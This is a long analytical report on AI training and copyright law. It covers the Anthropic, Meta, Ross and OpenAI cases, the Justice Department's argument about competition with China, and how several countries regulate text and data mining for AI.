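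Alsup refused the pause, reasoning in effect that any large loss would result from the extent of Anthropic's own wrongdoing. He did not discuss foreign rivals. He also did not need a forecast about the technology, because he had already held that training was lawful, and Anthropic had shown by buying millions of books that a developer could get them legally.

The parties settled in August 2025, before the Ninth Circuit acted on the appeal. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers only past conduct and sets no precedent, and because of it, no higher court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

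No class trial took place, so the trade associations' predictions about its effects were not tested, but the settlement shows how much liability one leading developer could absorb. The week it disclosed the price, Anthropic also announced that investors had put in $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so the settlement cost less than 1 per cent of the company's value. It has since released more capable models. A small firm with the same library could not have paid, and a judgment near $72 billion might have threatened even Anthropic. Some developers therefore had reason to fear ruin, but it does not follow that the industry would have moved abroad. More likely, large American companies would have bought licences and small ones would have struggled, which would have harmed competition among sellers.

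### Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen writers, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for using pirated books to train its Llama models. Chhabria ruled for Meta because he found that the writers had made the wrong arguments and had not gathered evidence for the right one. He said his decision did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

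The plaintiffs in Kadrey v. Meta argued that Llama might reproduce their books, but their own expert could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Judge Chhabria thought this reasoning circular, because an owner is entitled to a fee for a use only if the use is not fair. Judge Alsup had rejected the same argument in Bartz v. Anthropic.

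Chhabria thought the argument known as market dilution could win. A model trained on books can help people produce vast numbers of new ones quickly and cheaply, and these can take sales from the originals without copying a sentence. Chhabria held that the fourth factor covers this loss. He expected it to hurt little-known authors of genre fiction more than famous novelists, whose readers want a particular writer. A copyright owner who relies on dilution must produce evidence of it, and of how much the model's ability depends on training on copyrighted books. Meta had offered evidence that Llama had not reduced the authors' sales, and they had almost no evidence to rebut it.

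Chhabria wrote that Alsup's comparison to teaching schoolchildren does not answer the dilution argument, because a teacher cannot give one pupil the means to flood a market. The objection to the dilution argument is that copyright has normally protected authors from copies of their work, not from competition by new works. For example, an author who learns from other people's thrillers and then outsells them owes those writers nothing. Chhabria's answer depends on scale, and no appeals court had endorsed it when he wrote.

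He also dealt more directly than any other judge in the three cases with the claim that copyright liability would stop the technology, which he called "ridiculous". He wrote that developers expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from these products, and that if they needed copyrighted books as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them. If a court finds the copying unfair, the developers need permission but do not necessarily have to stop. Under *Google v. Oracle*, this reduces the weight of the public benefits, because the public may get the same models after the developers have paid.

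Meta's claim was about the technology in general, so Chhabria did not have to consider foreign developers that pay nothing. An argument about foreign competition is somewhat harder to dismiss, since only American developers would pay the licence fees. But his point about revenue still applies, because fees that are small beside the expected income are unlikely to decide which country leads. The argument becomes serious if millions of owners are too hard to find, or if some refuse to license their work at any price.

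The three trial judges assigned the factors as follows:

| Factor | Ross (2025) | Bartz, training copies | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Anthropic | Meta |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Authors | Authors |
| Amount taken | Ross | Anthropic | Meta |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of contrary evidence |

In each case, the party that won the first and fourth factors won on fair use. The Third Circuit judges asked Ross's lawyer, Davies, who should prevail if Ross won only the second and third factors, and he insisted that Ross should.

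### Why Ross is an imperfect test

Ross is the only one of the three cases in which a developer lost on training itself after warning about the American lead, but it is a poor test of whether the warning was true. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) notes that Ross's tool was not generative, used legal summaries with little creativity in them, and competed more directly with the owner's product than the models of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do. The company had also closed more than five years before the appeal was decided, so the ruling could not drive it abroad. The companies' nationalities fit the warning badly too, since Thomson Reuters is Canadian and RELX, which owns its main rival LexisNexis, is British.

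Legal AI has grown in the United States. Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI tools to law firms, reached a valuation of $8 billion in December 2025, ten months after Bibas's ruling. In June 2025 it had agreed with LexisNexis to give its users access to LexisNexis material, the kind of deal Chhabria expected developers to make. But Harvey builds on models that other companies trained, and courts have not finally decided whether that training was lawful, so Harvey's success does not show that a broad ruling against generative AI would be harmless.

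The distinction between generative AI and search tools may also be hard to maintain. Copyright scholar Sag (2025) calls it "murky" in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, a critique of the trial ruling, and criticises Bibas for not engaging with earlier cases that allowed copying for plagiarism detection or for searching digitised libraries. Ross returned only quotations from public documents, and in that respect its product looks less threatening to authors than a chatbot that can write a novel, but its case suffered because its customers no longer needed Westlaw.

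Reactions to the appeal ruling followed the same split as the amicus briefs. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which had supported Thomson Reuters. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, which had supported Ross, argues that the decision does a disservice to fair use. Mills reads the ruling as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. On that reading, the Third Circuit disagrees with both California judges, and its rule would matter far beyond legal research because publishers have been selling such licences to AI companies since 2023. Davies had objected to the idea at the argument, saying that any owner could claim afterwards that it would have sold the use itself.

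Ross has asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

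## The OpenAI copyright litigation and the Justice Department's filing

The Justice Department statement that Ross cited in September 2026 was filed in a much larger dispute in New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the models behind ChatGPT. The department, which had stayed out of Ross's appeal, told the New York judge that a strict ruling would help foreign rivals. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) believes the statement was the government's first direct intervention in a case about AI training.

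### The parties and the works

The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023 with more than a dozen authors, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 the federal courts sent about a dozen such suits to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The other news plaintiffs are eight newspapers, including the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Denver Post*; Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and IGN; the publisher of *Mother Jones*; and The Intercept.

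The authors' case covers 212 books. The news plaintiffs claim more than 10.8 million works, and their own experts say OpenAI used 6.3 million of them in training, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). The Times alone lists 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024.

The news plaintiffs want damages for each article rather than each newspaper issue. If every article on the Times's list counted, the statutory minimum of $750 a work would come to about $4.5 billion. If each daily issue counted as one work instead, the roughly 35,000 issues from those 97 years would bring the minimum to about $27 million. Stein's decision on how to count the works could therefore affect OpenAI's finances more than any licence fee.

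### The motions before Judge Stein

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and both groups of plaintiffs asked Stein for summary judgment. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which concerns the books, OpenAI argues that it copied them to find patterns in language and that ChatGPT almost never shows anyone the books' text. Its expert searched 95 million ChatGPT outputs and found 14 that repeated a passage from the 212 books, usually 32 words or fewer. The book plaintiffs' expert prompted the models 5.3 million times to continue passages from the books, and the longest stretch he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 per cent of the novel.

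The plaintiffs rely heavily on Judge Chhabria's market dilution argument from *Kadrey v. Meta*. To show how cheaply a model can produce competing works, the news plaintiffs calculate that generating a million 500-word articles costs about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. The author plaintiffs also object that OpenAI downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

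*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. Book publishers, record companies, and the unions of screenwriters and actors supported the plaintiffs. Library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the investment firm Khosla Ventures supported OpenAI and Microsoft. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which backs the plaintiffs, counted 52 briefs and said most supported the plaintiffs. The Wikimedia Foundation took neither side. It thought training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

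The parties finished their written arguments in November. As of 24 November, the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and Stein has not ruled.

### What the government told the judge

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) is 20 pages long and is dated 1 September, three days before the motions. The department uses the first four pages to explain why the government cares about the case, and makes almost all of its competitiveness argument there.

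The department starts from the president's policy, set out in a January 2025 executive order, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It then says that national security depends on AI, citing a 2022 Government Accountability Office warning that failing to adopt the technology could hinder defence. It adds that foreign adversaries want AI for the same purposes. It concludes that legal rules making it much harder to build an American AI industry threaten national security and give an advantage to adversaries "who are not so encumbered".

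The 2022 warning was about adopting AI, and the armed forces could just as well adopt a model whose developer had paid for the books used to train it. To connect copyright with defence, the department would need to show that licence fees would noticeably worsen or delay American models, and it offers no evidence of that.

The department also makes an argument about competition in the antitrust sense. It says that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, that the money would go mainly to old media companies with big archives, and that small publishers would lose a tool that helps them compete. This argument fits poorly with its warning about foreign adversaries. The largest American companies are the ones competing with China's best developers, so if they can afford licences, having to buy them is unlikely to stop them from competing.

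The department makes its most specific claim about foreign rivals in footnote 13. It takes "no position" on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible, but says that paid licences, whether or not they threatened the industry's existence, would at least put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law". The department never mentions China by name. The size of the disadvantage depends on whether licensing is feasible, because a strict ruling could stop some training altogether if it is not, but would be only a small handicap if licences were available and cheap. The reference to respect for American law is also slightly misplaced, since a developer that trains in Shanghai can avoid the fees without breaking that law.

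The rest of the filing is mostly ordinary copyright argument. On the first fair use factor, the department quotes Judge Alsup's description of training as "transformative—spectacularly so", because the developer copies an article to build a model rather than to inform a reader. The department argues that judges must treat training and a model's later answers as separate uses. It addresses the second and third factors in a footnote, saying both probably favour OpenAI.

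On the fourth factor, the department argues that only a substitute for the author's own expression counts as harm. It says that training cannot replace an article because it shows nothing to the public, and that answers that compete with an article without copying its expression do not count as harm either. To argue against market dilution, the department notes that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Under Chhabria's reasoning, it says, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published.

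Chhabria answered that kind of comparison by pointing to scale, since one writer cannot flood a market. The department replies that elected representatives should decide whether to rewrite copyright principles for a new technology. The same objection could be made to considering national dominance in AI, which Congress also did not list as a factor.

Sag, the copyright scholar who criticised the *Ross* trial ruling, agrees with most of the filing but thinks it separates training from answers too strictly. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. Nobody could fairly judge that training without considering the model's purpose. OpenAI's models are very different from this example, so his objection weakens the government's rule more than it weakens OpenAI's case.

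The fourth factor also covers the public benefits that judges must weigh under *Google v. Oracle*. Here the department describes writers who use AI, including some at the Times, and an independent writer who used a chatbot to dispute the paper's reporting on data centres' water use. It adds one sentence on national security, saying that AI can help officials analyse facts such as those in Times articles. This use involves no foreign rival, and American officials could use a licensed model in the same way. The department could have asked Stein to count the American lead as a public benefit, but it did not directly do so.

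In another footnote, the department says that even if Stein finds infringement, he should order only what is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. It adds that a tiny share of answers that reproduce articles would not justify a remedy that blocked the models' answers generally, let alone their training. The department does not mention foreign competitors there, although a judge considering an injunction has to weigh the public interest.

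The filing also does not address piracy. The law firm Sterne Kessler (2026) notes that the government's analysis does not depend on how a developer obtained the works. That question is central to the authors' case, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books.

### How the argument reached the government

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a plan for AI. OpenAI replied in March that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unlimited access to data and American ones lose fair use. Google also asked for rules that would allow training. In July the law professor Lee (2025) urged courts, Congress and the states to be cautious because AI innovation was a national priority. The Justice Department later relied on one of Lee's articles when it argued against the market dilution theory.

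A week after that testimony, President Trump presented the finished plan. He said that an AI programme could not succeed if it had to pay for every article and book, and that China was not paying. The written plan did not address copyright. In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations stating that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, and the department quoted that sentence to Stein.

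The sequence of events suggests that companies supplied the link between copyright and the race with China, since the January 2025 executive order had already declared the goal of AI dominance without mentioning copyright. But officials who wanted dominance could have made the connection themselves.

By September 2026 OpenAI was arguing differently in court. The public-benefits section of its motion focuses on how ChatGPT helps authors and names no foreign rival. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Microsoft introduces its case with benefits to pupils, scientists and pro bono lawyers, and tells Stein that "a copyright case is not the place to litigate every policy implication" of the technology. Microsoft was answering critics worried about AI's effects on society, but the remark applies equally to worries about China.

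This division of labour suits the companies. They can limit their arguments to the kind of benefit that Justice Breyer's test favours, while the government, which has more authority to speak about national interests, warns about foreign adversaries. OpenAI also used the government's support outside court. On 30 October it published extracts from 20 supporting briefs, including the government's, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

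### The copyright owners' replies

Copyright owners answer that licences already exist. In its brief, the Copyright Alliance cites OpenAI's 2023 agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, Amazon's 2025 agreement with the Times, and several between music companies and AI developers. The Creative Artists Agency, which represents film stars, joined a brief that took no formal position on the outcome but argued that training licences are workable.

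OpenAI replies, as Chhabria did, that this reasoning is circular. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), which supports neither party, adds that many deals buy access to material or avoid a lawsuit and do not establish a wider market. The government similarly notes in footnote 13 that publishers sell access to paywalled and up-to-the-minute material whether or not training is fair use. These are good answers on copyright law but weaker ones on competitiveness, where the only issue is whether American developers can pay and stay ahead, and OpenAI has been paying some publishers since 2023.

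The authors' second reply concerns the incentive to write. In their motion, according to the Authors Guild (2026), they call OpenAI's models "an existential threat to those who write and publish books". OpenAI's economist compared sales of more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books with sales of books OpenAI had not used for training, and found no significant difference. The comparison is useful, but the plaintiffs are mostly famous authors, whom Chhabria had expected dilution to hurt least, so it is weak evidence of the effect on an unknown romance writer. Books, films and music are also American exports, which is why Congress in 1998 treated foreign trade as a reason to strengthen copyright.

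In March 2025, more than 400 actors, directors and musicians, including Cate Blanchett, sent the White House a letter responding to the AI companies' submissions. They wrote that American leadership in AI "must not come at the expense of our essential creative industries".

Federal law already has a way to spread such a cost among taxpayers. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, if a company infringes a copyright for the government and with its authorisation or consent, the owner must sue the United States for compensation. The Justice Department states in its second footnote that it does not contend OpenAI's copying meets that description. So it asks Stein to consider the nation's interest in the copying without offering to pay for it. The department would presumably answer that fair use requires no payment. In *Charles River Bridge*, Justice Story would have had taxpayers bear a cost of this kind, and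 the FTC said much the same about Qualcomm in 2019.

### Whether licensing would slow American firms

The government is right that the burden would be unequal. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in a 2024 paper that they used 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. An American ruling would not have applied to that copying. How much the inequality matters depends on the price of licences, how badly developers need the material and what else limits each side.

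Licensing books for training looks affordable for the largest companies. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins agreed to license some non-fiction titles, reportedly to Microsoft, at $5,000 a book for three years. At that price, half a million books would cost $2.5 billion, or about $830 million a year. Microsoft's capital spending was about $88 billion in the year to June 2025, so the books would add less than 1 per cent. Licensing large newspapers also looks affordable, since Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

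Licensing the open web is much harder. Microsoft says that the training sets developers have disclosed grew from 2 trillion tokens in 2023 to about 18 trillion by late 2024. At 1,000 tokens per web page, 18 trillion tokens make 18 billion pages, and a fee of one cent per page would total $180 million. But if the pages belong to 100 million people, and it costs $50 to find each one and agree terms, this would cost another $5 billion, and many owners would never answer. This is the basis of OpenAI's claim that arranging a licence would cost vastly more than any one work is worth. Sag thinks a collecting society such as ASCAP, which licenses music on behalf of many composers, could manage millions of rights but not billions.

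Developers could also leave some material out of their training data. The news plaintiffs say that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). If so, a ruling that covered only news would do little damage to American models. In 2025, researchers tested the wider question of whether models need unlicensed copyrighted text at all, by training small models entirely on public-domain and openly licensed text. These performed about as well as models of the same size that Meta had released two years earlier. That is a respectable result, but AI models improve a great deal in two years, and nobody has shown that the method works for the most capable ones.

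Chinese developers have a more pressing problem than the cost of data. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that the difficulty was the American ban on exporting advanced chips. Chinese companies used pirated books for free for years, and their models still trailed the best American ones. But American companies were using unlicensed books too, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if only one side had to pay for them.

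On this evidence, paying for books and newspapers would probably not cause the United States to lose its lead. A ruling that required permission for every web page could do real harm unless Congress created some collective licence. Damages calculated per article could also do real harm, since Chinese developers would not owe them for training in China. Smaller American companies would suffer first. A start-up that could not afford licensed data might build on a free Chinese model, and that possibility connects the government's point about small firms with its point about foreign rivals better than the department did.

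### Signs to look for in the ruling

Alsup and Chhabria both ruled for the developers on training in 2025 without any government filing. If Stein does the same for the same reasons, his ruling will not show that the competitiveness argument mattered. It would also be weak evidence of that argument's influence if he adopted the department's separation of training from answers or quoted its line about Didion. That would mean the department's copyright analysis had persuaded him, and OpenAI and several professors presented much of the same analysis.

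Better evidence would be a sentence in the judge's fourth-factor analysis that counts the country's position against foreign developers as a public benefit. The evidence would be stronger still if he also found that the authors had suffered real harm but held that the benefit outweighed it, because the argument would then have decided a close question. A citation of footnote 13 as a reason not to require licences would be nearly as strong. A quotation from the executive order in the background section would show only that he had read the filing.

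If OpenAI loses, the competitiveness argument could still affect the remedy. Stein might refuse an injunction, or suspend one during an appeal, because it would leave American companies behind foreign ones. In *Qualcomm*, the judges mentioned national security only when they considered suspending the injunction during the appeal. If Stein instead wrote that national AI policy is a matter for Congress, that would show he had considered the argument and rejected it.

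The judge may also say nothing about the national interest. Sag would be surprised if a court cited it as the reason for interpreting the fair use statute a particular way, but not if judges considered it "below the surface", which an opinion would not show. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* supports the department's position on copyright, but predicts that judges will be sceptical because the department has filed so many bad briefs in other cases.

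OpenAI's downloads from Library Genesis offer a partial check. Alsup held that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use. If Stein excuses the downloads, he will go further than Alsup on a point the department did not argue, so the department's copyright analysis could not easily explain the difference. Any reference to foreign rivals in that part of the opinion would deserve particular attention.

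## Government decisions on copyright rules for AI training

Judge Stein can consider foreign rivals only as far as the fair use test allows, but legislators and ministers have no such limit. In many countries, the AI industry has asked them to relax copyright so that developers will work there. Companies usually want a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission. Some governments with such an exception let copyright owners opt out by marking their works.

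| Government | Commercial training on copyrighted works | Foreign competition in the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office (2025) | Sometimes fair use, sometimes needs a licence | Discussed briefly, as a reason to support both industries |
| Japan (2018) | Allowed, with limits | An aim of wider intellectual property policy |
| European Union (2019) | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Cited for scientific research |
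| United Kingdom (2026) | Needs permission; plan for an exception dropped | Cited, with doubts that reform would bring investment |
| Australia (2025) | Needs permission; exception ruled out | Protection of local creators came first |
| India (2025 proposal) | Allowed for a compulsory fee | Pay for creators and easy access for developers came first |
| China | No express exception; data must be lawful | State policy favours AI development |

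### The US Copyright Office

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, asked the public how the law should treat AI training. It received more than 10,000 comments. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that licensing could cost developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". Copyright owners replied that developers were already signing licences.

The U.S. Copyright Office, headed by Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* on 9 May 2025. In it, Perlmutter predicted that courts would find some AI training to be fair use and some not. She thought non-commercial research that does not let users reproduce the works would probably be fair use. Copying novels from a pirate site to generate competing fiction probably would not be, if the developer could reasonably have bought a licence. She also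 accepted the market dilution theory, which Judge Chhabria endorsed a month later and the Justice Department attacked in 2026.

Economic arguments barely affected her analysis of fair use. Under the fourth factor, she found strong claims of public benefit on both sides, and no copyright-related benefit that would change the balance. She accepted that licensing is easier for rich companies than for small ones, but left that problem to the antitrust agencies.

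She discussed rivalry with other countries only in the conclusion. She wrote that uses such as analysis and research are "critical to international competitiveness" and that their results rarely replace the works used in training, so these uses would often qualify as fair use. She added that supporting both the technology and the creative industries would do the most for American leadership in AI.

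This removes the conflict too easily. A developer trains a general-purpose model once, and the same model may both analyse medical scans and write romance novels. If the novels make the training unlawful, the hospital loses the model too, unless the developer pays. The Register partly answers this by saying that courts should consider what controls a developer places on outputs, so a company could improve its case by blocking the uses that harm authors. But such controls work best against copies of particular books, and outputs can dilute the market without copying any book.

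She advised Congress to let the licensing market develop. If it failed for some kinds of work, she suggested extended collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses works for a whole sector and individual owners can opt out. That would reduce the cost of finding millions of owners, which was the industry's strongest argument.

### The attempt to remove the Register

President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025, the day before the report came out. On 10 May a White House official emailed Perlmutter that she had also been dismissed. Trump named Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche acting librarian, and Perlmutter sued.

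Perlmutter alleges that the president removed her because he disagreed with the report, but nobody has proved that motive in court. The email dismissing her came a day after publication, and in July he publicly rejected the idea that developers should pay for everything they use to train their models. But the dismissals at the library had begun before the report appeared, and Perlmutter may have published it when she did because she expected to be dismissed next.

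A trial judge refused to protect Perlmutter from removal while her case continued. In *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025), the D.C. Circuit disagreed by two votes to one and ordered officials not to interfere with her work. Judge Florence Pan wrote that the removal was probably unlawful because only the Librarian of Congress can dismiss the Register of Copyrights, and Blanche's appointment as acting librarian was probably invalid. The Supreme Court left the order in place on 30 June 2026 but said it was not ruling on the merits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

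The House of Representatives also passed a bill in June 2026 that would reorganise several agencies of Congress, including the Copyright Office. Its sponsors presented it as a technical measure. Mullin (2026) disputes that description on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*. The dispute over the Register's job is about who controls advice to Congress, so its outcome will not settle whether her view of AI training was right.

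### Japan and the European Union

Japan's parliament passed Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act in May 2018, four years before ChatGPT, to replace a narrower exception from 2009. Japan's 2002 basic law on intellectual property gives the need to strengthen industry's international competitiveness as a reason for intellectual property policy, and officials promoted the 2018 change as a way to encourage innovation with big data and AI. The justification within copyright law was that an owner loses little when nobody reads or watches the copy.

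The Japanese article allows copying for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work". A company that copies a million novels to teach a model grammar and facts can rely on it, but one that trains a model on a single illustrator's drawings so that customers can produce similar pictures probably cannot. Under guidelines from 2024, the exception does not apply if enjoyment is even part of the purpose. It also does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, for example when a developer copies a database that its owner already licenses for analysis. The rule is generous, but it is narrower than the unrestricted version sometimes presented in lobbying elsewhere.

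The preamble to the European Union's 2019 copyright directive warns that Europe's competitive position in research could suffer unless lawmakers clear up the legal uncertainty around text and data mining. Article 3 therefore lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works to which they have lawful access. The European Commission had proposed a mining exception only for research. During the negotiations, lawmakers added Article 4, which covers everyone else, including companies, but lets copyright owners opt out. They justified it mainly by the need for legal certainty and private innovation.

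A publisher might opt out by adding a line to robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated programs should not visit. This works badly for copyright owners whose work appears on sites they do not control. An illustrator cannot edit the file on a fan's blog that reposts her drawings, so a developer that collects the blog will not see her objection. Copyright owners also complain that using the file can hide their sites from search engines.

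The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs. Its preamble applies this duty wherever the training takes place, so that no developer gains an advantage from lower copyright standards elsewhere. The duty would thus bind foreign developers too, as a product standard binds importers. Lawyers dispute whether a preamble can extend copyright law that far, and it is difficult to check what a company copied in Texas or Shanghai. But if Europe can enforce the duty, a developer that moves abroad can escape it only by giving up European customers.

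### The United Kingdom's abandoned exception

British law lets people copy works for computer analysis only in non-commercial research. The government proposed a general exception in 2022 and withdrew it the next year after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024 it proposed an exception that rights holders could opt out of, much like the EU's. The following month, the technology investor Matt Clifford recommended a regime "at least as competitive as the EU" in an AI plan he wrote for the government.

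The consultation drew 11,520 responses, most of them from copyright owners and many based on templates. Most rejected the proposed opt-out, which was meant to balance the interests of copyright owners and AI developers. Some AI companies and researchers also rejected it, because they thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries and so would not make Britain competitive.

On 18 March 2026, ministers wrote in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that the exception was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", citing the responses, the weak evidence and the pace of change abroad. They also doubted that reform would secure much investment in British AI, or that such investment would make the country much richer or safer. They will not change the law until they are confident that the change serves both industries.

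The UK government's economic study *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same day, explains why ministers were unsure. It compares the four options in the consultation. Officials thought existing law was a "significant constraint" on training general-purpose models in Britain. They expected a broad exception without an opt-out to help the AI sector most, and an exception with an opt-out to help less. The study gives no estimate in pounds for any option because officials thought the evidence was too poor.

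The strictest option would have required licences in all cases, including for models trained abroad and sold in Britain. Officials worried that overseas companies might delay their best models or leave the British market, which would hurt businesses that use AI. This warning about losing access to a technology is more plausible for Britain than for the United States, where the leading developers have their largest market.

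Both sides cite the size of their industries. The creative industries added £146 billion to the British economy in 2024, and the AI sector about £12 billion. But £62 billion of the creative industries' total comes from software and computer services, a category that includes many AI companies. The remaining £84 billion, from film, publishing, music, advertising and other creative work, is about seven times the AI sector's total. A minister concerned with national income could reasonably hesitate to favour AI at the expense of the creative industries, though AI might raise productivity throughout the economy.

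### Australia and India

Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian who chaired the Tech Council of Australia, told the National Press Club in July 2025 that changing Australia's copyright law could bring in billions of dollars in foreign investment. The next month, the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, asked for views on a text and data mining exception. Writers, musicians and news companies campaigned against the exception.

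Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out the exception on 26 October. She said AI offered the economy a great deal, but Australian creators had to benefit too and needed legal protection. She asked an advisory group to consider paid collective licences and a cheaper way to bring small copyright claims. Because the government rejected the exception despite a specific economic prediction, Australia is one of the few places where one can start to check that prediction.

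In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's commerce ministry proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, with no right for owners to refuse. In exchange, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money to creators. The committee thought that an exception without payment would leave creators with nothing, and that an opt-out would do little for small ones. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out.

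A developer would pay the fee only once it earned money from its model. At an illustrative rate of 1 per cent of revenue, a start-up earning $2 million would pay $20,000, and a company earning $20 billion would pay $200 million. This would largely answer the US government's complaint that only giant companies can afford licences. But a developer would pay the same for using ten books as for using ten million, and somebody would have to decide what each book was worth. The US Register of Copyrights had advised against compulsory licences partly because their rates become hard to change once an industry depends on them.

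The American technology industry dislikes these decisions. In *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Ross in court, contrasts Japan, Singapore, Israel and the EU with the "more restrictive or uncertain approaches" of Britain, Australia and India. It warns that innovation will move to permissive countries, and asks Washington to press for copyright exceptions abroad through trade agreements. If America's lead depended on having looser law than other countries, exporting these exceptions would undermine it, as would exporting section 230's protection.

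### What China requires

On paper, Chinese developers also face copyright restrictions, although the argument for relaxing American law assumes they do not. China's copyright law lists the permitted uses and has no express exception for training. The list ends with an open category, but it covers only uses provided for in another law or regulation. American developers have a more flexible defence because judges can consider any new kind of copying under fair use.

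Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to train on lawfully sourced data and respect intellectual property. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should check their training data for infringing material and leave it out. The 2023 rules also require them to keep politically forbidden content out of their models' answers, a burden American developers do not have.

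Chinese courts have been more lenient. *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence* (Lou, 2025) describes a Hangzhou case in which the company with Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued a platform whose users trained small add-on models to draw him. In September 2024 the court held the platform liable and awarded 30,000 yuan, about $4,200. But the judges said that training could be fair use if there was no evidence that the developer meant to reproduce the original expression or had unreasonably harmed the owner. The platform had not raised that defence. The appeal court upheld the result that December without deciding whether training could be fair use.

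Lou, a legal scholar in Macau, reads the ruling as deliberately leaving room for the AI industry. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for copyright rules "adapted to AI development". As of May 2025, the US Copyright Office had found no Chinese ruling on a claim that training a general-purpose model infringed copyright. DeepSeek openly described using a pirate library, which suggests that its engineers were not very worried about such a claim. American advocates are therefore right that copyright law puts little burden on Chinese developers, but the reason is lenient enforcement, which Beijing could tighten without passing a new law.

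### Getty Images and GEMA

Two European courts ruled on AI and copyright a week apart in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, a British company, over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many of the most interesting claims were dropped in this way.

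Getty still argued that bringing the finished model into Britain was like importing a pirated disc. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November, holding that a model which does not store the photographs is not an infringing copy of them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about early versions that reproduced its watermark. The judge recognised that the balance between the creative and AI industries mattered to society, but she decided only the remaining claims and did not rely on Britain's standing against other countries. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing-copy point, and in March 2026 DLA Piper expected any appeal to be many months away.

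On 11 November a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The judges held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in its parameters counted as copying. They found that the EU's text and data mining exception did not apply, because it allows copying to extract information, and the model had also stored the lyrics themselves. They refused to extend the exception by analogy, since that would leave songwriters without protection. This court, too, decided the case without relying on Europe's competitiveness in AI. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was not final.

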